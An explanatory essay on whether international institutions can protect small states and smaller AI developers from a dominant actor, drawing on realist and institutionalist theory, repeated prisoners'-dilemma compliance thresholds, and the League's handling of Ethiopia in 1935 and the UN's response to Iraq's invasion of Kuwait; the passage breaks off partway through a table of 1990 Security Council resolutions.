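# Whether international institutions can protect smaller states and AI developers from a dominant actor

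## What realists and institutionalists predict for weak states

International institutions are rules that states negotiate to govern how they cooperate and compete. Governments usually write the rules into treaties, and they often set up an organisation with a staff and a budget to administer them. Examples include the United Nations (UN), the World Trade Organization and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states). No police force enforces these treaties, and each member decides for itself whether to keep the rules it has accepted.

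Realists and institutionalists, two schools in the study of international relations, disagree about whether belonging to an institution helps a small state in a dispute with a dominant actor. A small state here means one that cannot, by itself, defend itself against the strongest states or seriously harm them. A dominant actor is one so strong that the others cannot make it comply by their own means. Realists hold that institutions reflect the power of their strongest members and have little effect of their own. Institutionalists hold that institutions help self-interested states cooperate by supplying information, making bargaining easier and making promises more credible, and that this can change what a strong state finds worthwhile.

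The question of whether an institution can hold its strongest members to its rules now also arises over artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies in a few countries build the frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. Other governments, and smaller developers with far less computing power, money or market reach, have reason to want a shared AI governance body. In such a body, several states, and sometimes companies, set or check the rules. Political scientists developed their answers to this question by studying wars, alliances and trade.

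### What "protect" can mean

At the extreme, protection means that a state survives, keeping its territory and its own government. Germany and the Soviet Union took both from Poland in 1939. A state can survive and still be coerced if a stronger one can change its policy through threats, blockades or limited force. A weak state may also want a fair hearing in a forum that applies the same rules to both sides, compensation for a harm it could not prevent, or access to a technology that others could withhold.

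A weak state can survive without being free from coercion or having a court that its opponent accepts. Nicaragua survived the 1980s as a state, but the United States mined its waters and denied the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which Washington had previously accepted. Kenneth Waltz, a founder of modern realism, cites the episode in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) as an example of a strong state disregarding the law at its whim.

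The United States, the strongest state, had its own reason to put access to nuclear technology under common rules. *The False Premise of Realism* (Ruggie, 1995) quotes Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asking the Senate to approve the International Atomic Energy Agency. Dulles argued that atomic materials and know-how would spread with or without an agency, and that unsupervised spread was the greater danger.

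Some kinds of protection also require more sacrifice from the dominant state than others. Giving up a conquest, for example, is a much larger sacrifice than answering a complaint before a panel. Both schools start from self-interest, so both should predict more of the protections that require little sacrifice than of those that require a lot.

### The realist argument

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, builds the realist case from five assumptions. States live in anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above them. Every state has some capacity to hurt others. No state can be certain of another's intentions, and friendly intentions can turn hostile quickly. States want above all to survive. They think strategically about how to survive, although they sometimes miscalculate.

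Although none of these assumptions describes an aggressive state, together they imply that a government will fear its neighbours, look after itself and prefer more relative power to less, because it cannot rule out an attack and has nobody to call if one comes. Mearsheimer accepts that states form alliances, but he regards them as temporary, since a partner may later become an enemy. The implication for small states is bleak, because they are the least able to follow the advice to rely on themselves.

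On the same premises, cheating and concern about relative gains limit cooperation of every kind. Relative gains are what one party gains compared with the other. Suppose an agreement would bring state A three units of benefit and state B five. A will sign if it counts only its own benefit, but it may refuse if it fears that B will turn the larger share into military strength, even if B cannot cheat. Mearsheimer thinks concern about relative gains cannot be confined to security, because military strength depends on economic strength. He cites studies of international communications, non-tariff trade barriers and American policy towards Japan, in which governments worried a good deal about how the gains would be divided and little about cheating.

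Institutions play a small part in Mearsheimer's argument. He claims that the most powerful states create and shape them to keep or increase their share of world power. He argues that the balance between two superpowers kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and that NATO was largely an American tool for managing that balance.

Waltz also describes what has happened when rules no longer suited a powerful state. The Bretton Woods system, the monetary order that followed the Second World War, strongly affected the states in it, but the United States overturned it in 1971 after finding that it no longer served American interests. Weak states also have trouble building institutions of their own. Around 1991, France and Germany hoped to develop a European defence identity outside NATO. Washington sent European members a letter warning against independent positions on defence, and the plan ended up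 inside NATO as its "European pillar".

Waltz also argues that when two states depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one has more ways to influence the other, a point that matters for technology. He distrusts the word "interdependence" because it makes unequal relations sound equal. A small state may have the stronger position on a particular issue, but a strong state can use its advantages on one issue to gain influence on another, as the United States did when it used its economic power for political and security ends.

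Waltz admits that he expected NATO to dwindle after the Cold War and eventually disappear. Instead it took in new members. He argues that NATO survived because the United States wanted it to, which is at least a claim that can be checked. He also blames his error on underestimating "America's folly", which is a less satisfactory explanation. Waltz allows that the strongest state can respond to the pressures of its situation or ignore them, so a realist can afterwards explain almost anything it does.

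The European Defence Community, a plan for a common European army, failed in 1954 although the United States backed it. Waltz cites the failure as proof that weaker states struggle to build institutions, but it also shows that a dominant state can fail to get the institution it wants.

### Why realists distrust collective security

Collective security would help small states more than any other institution. Under it, all members promise to act against any member that attacks another. If it worked, a country of a million people could rely on the armies of the whole membership. Woodrow Wilson and others developed the idea early in the twentieth century, and it became the basis of the League of Nations.

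Mearsheimer argues that collective security makes three demands on states. They must give up force as a way of changing the status quo, respond automatically to an attack on any state as if it were an attack on themselves, and trust each other to do both. He thinks the scheme fails on the demand for trust. It exists because some states may become aggressors, so its supporters already concede that no state can be sure of another's intentions. Members would therefore still fear each other, which is the problem the scheme was supposed to solve.

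He then lists nine practical difficulties with collective security. Members have to agree on who the aggressor is, and historians still argue about who started the First World War. They have to believe that all aggression is wrong, though Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1979 removed the murderous Pol Pot. Friendship makes states reluctant to act against an aggressor (he cannot imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel), and old enmity makes them reluctant to work together, since few Europeans would welcome Germany and Russia as joint guardians of order. Members will try to shift the burden onto each other. A large coalition assembles slowly. Every local war becomes an international one, when states may prefer to contain the fighting. Automatic commitments take away a parliament's freedom to debate whether to fight. Lastly, members must find war repellent enough to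 renounce it, yet be ready to wage it on another state's behalf.

Of these objections, disputes about who started a war matter less when a large army has openly crossed a recognised border. Delay and burden-shifting are harder to dismiss, especially for small states, which may fall in days. Mearsheimer therefore warns that a state that neglects its own defences and alliances because it trusts the promise of collective security will be in serious danger if that promise fails.

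Collective security faces a further difficulty when the attacker is the dominant actor. It works by confronting a lone aggressor with overwhelming force. If no coalition can muster that force against the strongest state, collective security cannot protect that state's victims, however sincere the other members are. The UN's founders openly built this limit into it. In Ruggie's account of Franklin Roosevelt's design, the permanent members of the Security Council could use the system but were themselves exempt from it.

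### The institutionalist argument

The best-known statement of institutionalism is Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). In the passages that Mearsheimer quotes, Keohane accepts the realist view that states are rational egoists and sets out to show that pessimism does not necessarily follow. States often have mixed interests, because they would gain from an agreement but would also gain from breaking it. The standard model is the prisoners' dilemma, in which two states are better off if both keep an agreement than if both break it, but each does better by breaking it, whatever the other does.

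Institutions can change that calculation in four ways. They make dealings between the same states more frequent, so that a cheat today puts tomorrow's gains at risk, gives the victim a chance to retaliate and earns the cheat a bad name. They tie issues together, so that a breach over fishing may cost a state something over trade. They supply information through monitoring, which makes it likelier that others will catch a cheat and gives victims an early warning. And they make each new agreement cheaper to negotiate and watch over, because the forum, the procedures and the staff already exist. (How patient a state must be, and how heavy the penalty, before keeping the rules pays is a matter for formal models.)

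Two of these mechanisms clearly help small states. A government with few diplomats and no spy satellites gains more from shared monitoring than a superpower does. A small state that cannot retaliate on the issue where it is harmed may be able to retaliate on another.

The Falklands War of 1982 is an example of such linking, although the state asking for help was a strong one. After the fighting began, Britain wanted its European Community partners to keep up economic sanctions on Argentina, but several were reluctant. According to Lisa Martin's study, Britain made concessions on the Community budget and farm policy, and the partners kept the sanctions. Mearsheimer objected that no core interests were at stake and that Britain could have struck the same bargain outside the Community. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, answer that the link between budget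 and sanctions would not have existed without the Community. They add that outside it only the Commonwealth and the United States gave Britain significant support, and that the American help came later. They argue persuasively that the Community made the deal easier, but they don't quite establish that the deal was impossible without it.

Realists and institutionalists moved closer together on relative gains. Keohane conceded that he had underplayed conflicts over distribution, but he and Martin then argued that these conflicts make institutions useful. When several agreements are possible and each favours different states, an institution can single one out for everyone to settle on. It can also publish figures that show whether gains even out over time. Keohane and Martin cite work by Duncan Snidal to argue that relative gains matter little once more than two states are involved.

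In a passage that Mearsheimer quotes, Snidal allows that concern about relative gains may still matter when there are few parties or important asymmetries among them. A small state facing a dominant one is in that position, so Snidal's reassuring result is weakest in the case where a small state would most like to rely on it.

Keohane and Martin distance their theory from collective security in Wilson's sense. They expect neither cooperation nor institutions where leaders see no benefit to themselves in cooperating, and they write that an institution will not matter between two states whose interests are completely opposed. Their theory therefore covers cases where the strong state still wants something from the relationship. If a dominant state wants a neighbour's territory more than anything continued cooperation could bring, the theory predicts no protection for the neighbour.

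### Leaders who built institutions anyway

John Ruggie challenged the realists on different grounds. He studied what American leaders did after 1945, often against the advice of the leading realists of the day. George Kennan, then a diplomat in Moscow, urged the US government to drop the plans for the UN, but it went ahead with them.

Ruggie's most useful example involving a weak state is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. President Eisenhower was furious with his allies and took the matter to the UN, where American resolutions called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign forces. The attackers had claimed to be policing the Suez Canal and said they would hand the job to a UN force if one existed. So the UN created a force from ten middle-sized and smaller countries. It grew to 6,000 troops and supervised the withdrawal. Hans Morgenthau, the senior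 academic realist in America, thought the United States should have wanted its allies to win quickly.

Egypt got real protection from two much stronger European states because the United States, the strongest state of all, was on its side and put heavy economic pressure on Britain, so realists can claim the case as support for their view. The UN gave the attackers a way to leave without admitting defeat, which American pressure alone might not have done as neatly.

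Ruggie's other main example is NATO. President Truman could have promised help to chosen European countries one at a time, but he chose a treaty that offered every member equal protection under a common security guarantee, which is a commitment to defend a state and not merely to respect it or consult about it. Kennan would have preferred commitments limited in time and tied to particular dangers, an approach that gives the least useful ally the weakest promise. Ruggie argues that a single general commitment is also easier to sustain over decades than several separate ones, and he doubts that NATO would have outlived the Cold War in Kennan's form.

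The treaty still lets each member decide which measures are necessary. Senator Robert Taft, who voted against it, objected that it would oblige the United States to defend a member "even though the aggressor may be another member of the pact".

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) argues that a dominant state has a motive to limit its own power. A state that has just won a major war knows that its lead will shrink. If it then sets up rules that restrain its own power as well as everyone else's, weaker states have less reason to resist it, and the rules continue to work in its favour after its strength has declined. Henry Nau summarises the argument in Jervis, Nau and Schweller, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters about the book. He notes that Ikenberry found such orders more likely when the gap in power is extreme and when the states involved are democracies.

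This is the most hopeful of these theories for a weak state, because an extreme gap in power makes the bargain more likely. But a leader that expects its advantage to grow, or that no longer cares whether others accept its lead, has little reason to make concessions to win their consent.

Randall Schweller objects that an institution is either an instrument of strong states, in which case it can bind only the weak, or independent of them, in which case it lacks the power to bind the strong. He argues that America's allies stayed loyal after the Cold War because they believed American intentions were benign. Nau points out that this is an odd explanation for a realist to give, since the realist argument starts from uncertainty about intentions.

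Robert Jervis, in the same exchange, accepts that no institution will stop a major power at the moment of decision, but he argues that institutions can have an effect in the years before it. Officials get used to working through a forum, interest groups grow up around it, and governments may lack some tools in a crisis because they never developed them. West Germany, for example, had less need of nuclear weapons because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. An institution that could not stop a war in a crisis might therefore still keep relations from reaching a crisis. But Jervis thinks the power and insularity of the United States let it resist much of this process, and he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry for that reason.

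### Shelter

All of these writers look at institutions mainly from the perspective of strong states. A smaller literature is about what small states are trying to do. Alyson Bailes, Bradley Thayer and Baldur Thorhallsson set out one account of this, shelter theory, in a 2016 article, *Alliance Theory and Alliance "Shelter"*, and Thorhallsson has applied it at length to his own country, Iceland.

On this view, a small state differs from a large one in kind. It has a narrow economy, a tiny diplomatic service and little or no army, so a shock that a large country would absorb can overwhelm it. It therefore seeks shelter from larger states and organisations. The shelter may be political (military and diplomatic backing), economic (loans, markets, a stable currency) or societal (education and the flow of people and ideas). It can lower the risk before a crisis, limit the damage during one and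 help with recovery afterwards. In return, the small state gives up some freedom of action, because whoever provides the shelter gains a say in its policy.

Waltz quotes a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but not on that of one of their own. He takes this to mean that a dominant power is easier to live with at a distance than next door. Small states have often chosen a distant protector, which is reasonable until that protector becomes the threat and they depend for their security on the state that endangers them.

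Organisations may ease the problem by spreading a small state's dependence over several members. This improves the state's outside option, which is what it can obtain if it ignores or leaves an agreement. The theory does not imply that the remaining members could resist the strongest one.

### What each side expects to observe

By the end of the exchange, realists and institutionalists agreed on more than its tone suggests. Both expect states to pursue their own interests and strong states to play the largest part in designing institutions. When Keohane and Martin wrote that institutions make a difference "in conjunction with power realities", Waltz answered that they had in effect adopted his position.

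For Keohane and Martin, institutions have an independent effect if, "controlling for the effects of power and interests, it matters whether they exist". Realists and institutionalists would predict different results for two disputes with the same small state, the same dominant state and the same stakes, where an institution governs only one of the disputes. Realists expect nearly the same outcome in both. Institutionalists expect the small state to do better in the dispute governed by the institution, provided that the dominant state still wants something from continued cooperation.

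Some kinds of protection test the two theories better than others. Realists predict that a dominant state may conquer a neighbour despite a treaty, and institutionalists don't deny it. Both theories can also explain why a small state survives when a great power needs it. The informative cases are those in which a strong state could have got its way with losses it could bear, but instead gave a hearing, paid compensation, dropped a threat or kept a technology available because breaking the rules would have harmed its interests elsewhere.

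Keohane and Martin acknowledge that clean comparisons are rare because institutions seldom change while everything else stays the same. They suggest studying cases where power shifts quickly but the institution does not, or where similar power shifts occur in regions with different institutions. NATO after 1989 is a natural candidate, and the evidence is mixed. The alliance survived and grew, which neither Mearsheimer nor Waltz foresaw. But in July 1990, within weeks of NATO's promise to draw up new force plans together, its main European members announced large unilateral cuts without waiting for those plans.

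Treaties against oil pollution from ships provide better evidence. Ronald Mitchell studied them and found that compliance depended on how the parties had framed the rule. New requirements for the kinds of tanks that ships could use cut deliberate discharges dramatically. He could rule out other plausible causes, so the design of the rule seems to have caused the drop. However, the case did not involve a small state resisting a dominant one, so it shows that rules can change behavior but leaves open whether they can do so in that situation.

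Jervis's argument complicates any such test. If an institution has shaped what a strong state wants and which tools it has for twenty years, an analyst who holds interests constant at the moment of the dispute leaves out part of the institution's effect and so underestimates it. An analyst can just as easily overestimate the effect, because a strong state that never wanted to use force looks, from outside, much like one that an institution has restrained. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the dominant state wanted before the rules constrained it and what it gave up by following them.

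## When a dominant member keeps to shared rules

Institutionalists expect a strong state to keep an agreement when future cooperation is worth more to it than cheating today. Quantifying that comparison with game theory shows why a dominant actor may break a rule that equals would keep. The usual model is the prisoners' dilemma, played repeatedly by the same two parties.

### The compliance threshold

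In every round each party either keeps the agreement or breaks it. Four letters stand for what it can receive:

- T (temptation): it cheats while the other complies.
- R (reward): both comply.
- P (punishment): both cheat.
- S (the "sucker's payoff"): it complies while the other cheats.

The game is a prisoners' dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

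If the parties play once, both cheat. They also cheat in every round if they play a hundred rounds and know that the hundredth is the last. Both will cheat in the final round because nobody can punish them afterward. They therefore have no future cooperation to lose by cheating in round ninety-nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Slantchev (2004) therefore studies lasting cooperation in games with no known end.

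A party's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it cares about later rounds. A payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes in the next round, and δ² if it comes in the round after that. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last.

Now suppose that the other side complies until the first breach and never again afterwards, a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger. Complying for ever is worth

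R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Cheating now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Compliance pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the compliance threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold is what a party gains today by cheating, divided by how far its payoff drops once the others stop complying. With the numbers above, that is 2/4, or 0.5, so a party will comply if it values the next round at least half as much as this one.

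S does not appear in the formula because a purely self-interested cheat takes no account of how badly the victim suffers. S does affect the weak state's decision whether to take part. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) includes small losses from being exploited among the conditions that make cooperation more likely.

### What a strong outside option does

Each party has its own payoffs and therefore its own threshold. A dominant actor with a large home market, its own technology and a strong army may do nearly as well without the agreement as with it. In the model, this means a high P, the actor's outside option once cooperation has ended. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, similarly defines the more powerful state on an issue as the one with less to lose if cooperation fails.

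| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party that needs the agreement | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A dominant actor that does well alone | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| The same actor, facing a penalty for cheating | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| The same actor, offered better terms | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| An actor that does as well alone as in the agreement | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

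The actor in the last row has a threshold of 1, and δ is always below 1, so no amount of patience keeps it to the rules. Strictly, its game is no longer a prisoners' dilemma, because mutual cheating leaves it no worse off than mutual cooperation. A penalty that cuts its T to 4 leaves the threshold at 1. Patience on the weaker side can't make up for a lack of it on the stronger side, because the grim trigger works only if each player's discount factor is high enough, as Maor (2010) notes in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*.

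An institution mainly changes T. It can make cheating less profitable by defining what counts as a breach, publicising breaches and organising penalties. It has little influence over P, which depends on what the dominant actor owns and whom else it can deal with. The other members can lower P if they control something the dominant actor needs and withhold it together. An institution may help them coordinate, but it cannot give them leverage they do not have.

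Better terms for a dominant member look like an effective way to keep it to the rules, since in the table raising R by half a point does more than lowering T by a full point. But those terms usually come out of the weaker members' share. In Fearon's model, the less a state loses from having no deal, the likelier it is that only deals favouring that state will be enforceable. Weaker states accept lopsided terms because their alternative is worse. So when a dominant actor keeps a rule, it may already have shaped that rule in its own favour.

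### Detection and punishment

Fearon also measures the value of monitoring. In his model, a state that cheats collects the temptation payoff until the others notice and respond. This delay is equivalent to a "round", and his condition for compliance is the same threshold with δ = e^(−rΔ), where r is the yearly rate at which a state discounts the future and Δ is the delay in years. At a rate of 10 percent, a party with a threshold of 0.5 complies if the others would respond within about seven years. For the dominant actor, with a threshold of 0.8, the limit is a little over two years, and the penalty in the table raises it to about four. Faster detection therefore has the same effect as greater patience, and a shared inspectorate can speed up detection even when it has no power to punish.

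Punishment is a harder problem for small states. The grim trigger requires them to refuse to cooperate for ever, which few would do. Slantchev considers punishers who forgive after a fixed time. In his example, which also has a grim-trigger threshold of 0.5, one round of punishment never deters cheating, and two rounds deter it only if δ is at least about 0.62.

The same calculation is much less encouraging for the dominant actor with P = 2.5. It gains 2 at once by cheating and loses only 0.5 in each round of punishment. Four rounds cannot deter it, however patient it is. Five can, but only if δ is about 0.93 or higher. A weaker member with P = 1 loses 2 in each round it punishes, four times what the dominant actor loses. This makes small states' threats of a long boycott hard to believe, unless many of them share the loss or they can withhold something that hurts them less.

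States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and a long future can make agreement harder. Fearon shows that the longer a deal will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms. He cites a June 1955 memo in which Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up that bargaining power for little in return. When several states negotiate, a state that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it. France and Germany used that threat against Britain in the talks on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that revised the European Community's rules. Small states are more exposed to this threat because an agreement can usually work without any one of them.

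Fearon's argument also gives a reason not to read too much into good compliance records. States have little reason to negotiate seriously over rules they expect nobody to keep, so the treaties that exist tend to be ones that looked enforceable from the start.

### Relative gains

So far each party has cared only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, put the realist objection into a formula:

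U = V − k(W − V).

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the difference between them. U is the deal's value to the state after adjusting for that difference. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies.

Lieshout (1992, *Neo-institutional realism*) tests the formula on a deal that brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. With k = 0.7, the first state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, just above zero, so it accepts. If k rises to 0.8, as it might for a weaker party that fears its partner, the value falls to −3, and the state rejects a deal that would have made it 25 units better off.

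Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what happens to a state that refuses to cooperate. A country facing destruction by a third state will accept an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. This objection matters a lot for small states, which are often the ones in need.

Fearon asks why the two sides cannot divide the gains differently. If the partner in Lieshout's example gives the weaker side two units, the split becomes 27 and 58, and the deal is worth 2.2 to the weaker side even with k = 0.8. Concern about relative gains therefore blocks a deal only if something also prevents such a transfer, and Fearon complains that realists have not explained when that would happen.

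Concern about relative gains can also weaken a dominant actor's reasons to comply. Suppose the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, and k, the weight on relative gains, is 0.5. Cheating alone then gives 7.5, because the cheat also values being 5 units ahead. The payoffs for mutual cooperation (R) and mutual cheating (P) stay the same, so the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

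Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argues that relative gains matter less as the number of parties grows. A simplified version of Lieshout's deal shows why. Suppose the state compares its gain of 25 units with the average gain of all other states. If its partner is the only other state, that average is 60. If there is also one bystander that gains nothing, the average drops to 30, so with k = 0.8 the deal is worth 21 to the state, and it accepts. With nine such bystanders, the average is 6, which is less than the state's own gain.

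The example works only if the state cares about the bystanders as much as about its partner. A small country that fears one neighbour does not care about them equally, and Snidal allows that such asymmetries may matter. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof meant to avoid relying on them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, still found two inaccurate assumptions behind the claim. Adding members to an institution probably eases the problem mainly among states of similar size.

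Treating k as a fixed trait of states may also be a mistake. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, follows Robert Powell in arguing that a state's concern about relative gains results from how dangerous its surroundings are. On that view, k should be low where force is unlikely and high where a partner could use its gains to attack.

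### What the model leaves out

An election can replace leaders who valued an agreement with others who do not, and Fearon lists elections and unstable governments among the things that lead a state to give less weight to the future. Parts of the same government may also disagree about costs. Fearon reports Matthew Evangelista's argument that Eisenhower and Dulles thought the arms race costly, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, did not.

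The model doesn't explain norms either. Some officials obey a treaty because they think they should. Lowering T can represent this, but it doesn't explain where the scruple comes from or how long it will last. The model also assumes that everyone sees correctly what the others did. If inspectors mistake an accident for cheating, the grim trigger ends cooperation for good. More forgiving rules avoid that, but they require the higher thresholds that Slantchev calculated.

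The most serious omission is a contest that one side can win for good. The threshold depends on later rounds in which the victim can still retaliate. As the same blog post points out, a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoners' dilemma. Fearon gives the example of factions that agree to share power after a civil war. The faction that gains control of the state may need to cheat only once to weaken its rivals permanently.

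This matters for AI if a lead could become permanent. A state or company might believe that breaking an agreement would let it reach some level of capability first, and that its systems would then help it build better ones faster than anyone could follow. Suppose this permanent lead is worth 4 in every later round, and a failed attempt leaves the dominant actor from the table with 2.5. If that actor thinks its chance of success is at least one in three, it expects at least 3 a round after cheating. Complying gives it 3, so no δ is high enough to deter it. For a party with P = 1, the chance would have to be at least two in three.

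The more an actor values the future, the more a permanent lead is worth to it. When cheating is likely enough to secure such a lead, an institution that encourages its members to think long term would therefore make cheating more attractive. The other members may be unable to punish the leader afterwards, so before its lead is secure they would have to detect the breach and withhold whatever it still needs. It is uncertain whether any AI lead could last permanently, but an actor that believes it could has the same reason to cheat.

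### Five questions for each case

No historical dispute comes with values for T, R, P and δ, but five questions get at the same things.

1. Was the dominant actor the threat, the protector or absent? If it was the threat, its own threshold decides the matter. If it was the protector, a good result may owe more to its power than to the rules.
2. Could it block decisions? An actor that can veto its own penalty faces a T of 5, whatever the treaty provides.
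3. What could the weaker members withhold? This determines how far they could lower the dominant actor's P, and whether they could afford to keep doing so.
4. Was a breach visible? Others can respond quickly to an army crossing a border, but a hidden breach may pay for years.
5. What did the weak party obtain? It might be survival, an end to coercion, a hearing, compensation or access to a technology, and a favourable ruling that the stronger side ignores is only a hearing.

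## Ethiopia in 1935 and Kuwait in 1990

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and annexed it seven months later. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost it within seven months. Each invader and its victim belonged to an organisation whose members had promised to act against aggression. Neither invader was the dominant actor, since Britain and France together were stronger than Italy, and the United States was far stronger than Iraq. The two cases therefore test whether an organisation's strongest members will protect a weak member from an aggressor less powerful than themselves.

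### The League's promise to Ethiopia

The League of Nations began work in 1920, and Ethiopia joined in 1923. Under Article 10 of the League's founding treaty, as printed in UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*, members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" each other's territory and independence. The article did not specify how they would do this, but said the League's Council would "advise upon the means".

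Under Article 16, if a member went to war without first trying arbitration or an inquiry, the others had to treat this as an act of war against themselves and immediately cut off all trade, finance and travel with it. The Council could only recommend what military force each government should contribute. In 1921 the members loosened the economic duty by agreeing that each government would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred and that sanctions could come in stages.

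Most League decisions needed the consent of every member present, and Italy had a permanent seat on the Council. But when the Council reported on a dispute, the votes of the parties to it did not count, so Italy could delay a verdict against itself but not veto one.

Italy already held Eritrea and Somaliland on Ethiopia's borders. Its dictator, Benito Mussolini, wanted an empire and revenge for Ethiopia's victory over an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. In 1930 Italy built a fort at Walwal, an oasis well beyond the frontier that the two countries had agreed in 1928, and in December 1934 Italian and Ethiopian troops fought there. Ethiopia appealed to the League on 3 January 1935, nine months before Italy invaded. The League spent those months on inquiries and conciliation while Italy shipped soldiers to Africa. Britain and France stopped arms sales to both sides, which mainly hurt Ethiopia, because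 Italy made its own weapons. Italy began the war with nearly 600 aircraft to Ethiopia's 13.

On 7 October, only four days after the invasion, the other members of the League's Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. About fifty states backed sanctions, which took effect on 18 November. The sanctions banned arms sales and loans to Italy, imports of Italian goods, and exports of rubber, tin and a few other materials to Italy.

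The list left out oil, without which Italy could not have kept its trucks, tanks and aircraft moving. One objection was that the United States, the largest producer, did not belong to the League and might sell more. In February 1936, League experts concluded that an oil embargo would take effect within about three and a half months if American sales stayed at their normal level. The war ended less than three months after they reached that conclusion. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He was probably exaggerating, but the experts' estimate suggests that an embargo begun in November 1935 would have taken effect before the war ended.

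Britain and France also left the Suez Canal open, although it was the short route for Italian troops and supplies. An 1888 convention required the canal to stay open to all ships in war and peace. But League members had agreed in Article 20 of the Covenant that it overrode any conflicting obligations among themselves, so the legal objection to closing the canal was disputable. The British government worried more that closing it would mean war with Italy.

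### What Britain and France feared to lose

Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, which was rearming under Hitler. In 1934, after Austrian Nazis murdered Austria's chancellor, Mussolini had sent troops to the Austrian border to deter a German takeover. A friendly Italy would also let France move divisions from the Alps to the German frontier. In January 1935 the French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, signed agreements with Mussolini in Rome, and Mussolini came away believing France would not obstruct him in Ethiopia. In April the British, French and Italian leaders met at Stresa and declared a common front.

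British planners expected to beat Italy at sea but feared losing ships they might need against Germany or Japan. They also doubted that France would fight alongside Britain. Meanwhile, the British public strongly favoured the League, and in November 1935 the government won an election on a promise to support it.

A month later the British foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, and Laval secretly agreed on a plan to end the war. Italy would have received large areas of Ethiopia and economic control of much of the south, and Ethiopia would have received a narrow corridor to the sea. The French press published the plan within days. The outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign, and Laval's government fell in January. The affair is some evidence that League membership mattered inside Britain, where voters punished a minister for rewarding aggression, but it did not lead to an oil embargo.

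On 7 March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which it had promised to keep demilitarised. France now wanted Italy's friendship even more. Italian forces, which used mustard gas during the campaign, took Addis Ababa on 5 May. Emperor Haile Selassie went into exile and spoke to the League Assembly on 30 June. League members ended the sanctions in July.

Britain and France valued future cooperation, as institutionalists expect, but they most wanted it with Italy, so concern for the future made them less willing to punish Italy. Ethiopia could offer them little by comparison. Monitoring would not have helped, since nobody doubted that Italy had invaded Ethiopia. The states that could have cut off Italy's oil and closed the Suez Canal to it judged that doing so would hurt them more than Ethiopia's defeat would.

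The League heard Ethiopia's case, ruled in its favour and imposed partial sanctions on Italy, but it did not save the state from conquest. British, Ethiopian and other Allied forces drove the Italians out in 1941, after Italy entered the Second World War on Germany's side.

### How the Security Council decides

The UN replaced the League after that war, and its founders changed how enforcement would work. The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia (in 1990, the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting no. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

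When the UN Security Council finds a threat to peace or an act of aggression, it can order sanctions that bind every member, and it can authorise force. The UN's founders expected governments to provide it with troops, but none has signed the necessary agreements, so the Council instead authorises willing states to act.

The fifteen-member Security Council can thus commit all UN members without the consent of each, which the League could not do. In exchange, the permanent members received a veto. A permanent member must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement of that member's own dispute, but it may vote on enforcement measures against itself. If Italy had held such a veto in 1935, it could have blocked the verdict that the League reached in four days. Russia has used its veto this way over Ukraine.

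During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union vetoed Security Council action against themselves and their allies. The Council could recommend military help for South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. By 1990 the two governments were cooperating, and none of China, France or Britain wanted to defend Iraq.

### Kuwait's rescue

Iraq came out of its long war with Iran heavily in debt, partly to Kuwait, and accused Kuwait of driving down the oil price by pumping too much. On 2 August 1990 Iraq's army invaded Kuwait and occupied it in about two days. Iraq soon announced that it had annexed the country.

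The UN Security Council met on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. Five of the resolutions it passed that year show how it moved from demanding Iraq's withdrawal to authorising war.

| Resolution | Date in 1990 | Vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 2 August | 14 for, Yemen not voting | Condemned the invasion and demanded immediate, unconditional withdrawal |
| 661 | 6 August | 13 for, Cuba and Yemen abstaining | Imposed a trade and financial embargo |
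| 662 | 9 August | 15 for | Declared the annexation void |
| 665 | 25 August | 13 for, Cuba and Yemen abstaining | Authorised a naval blockade to enforce the embargo |
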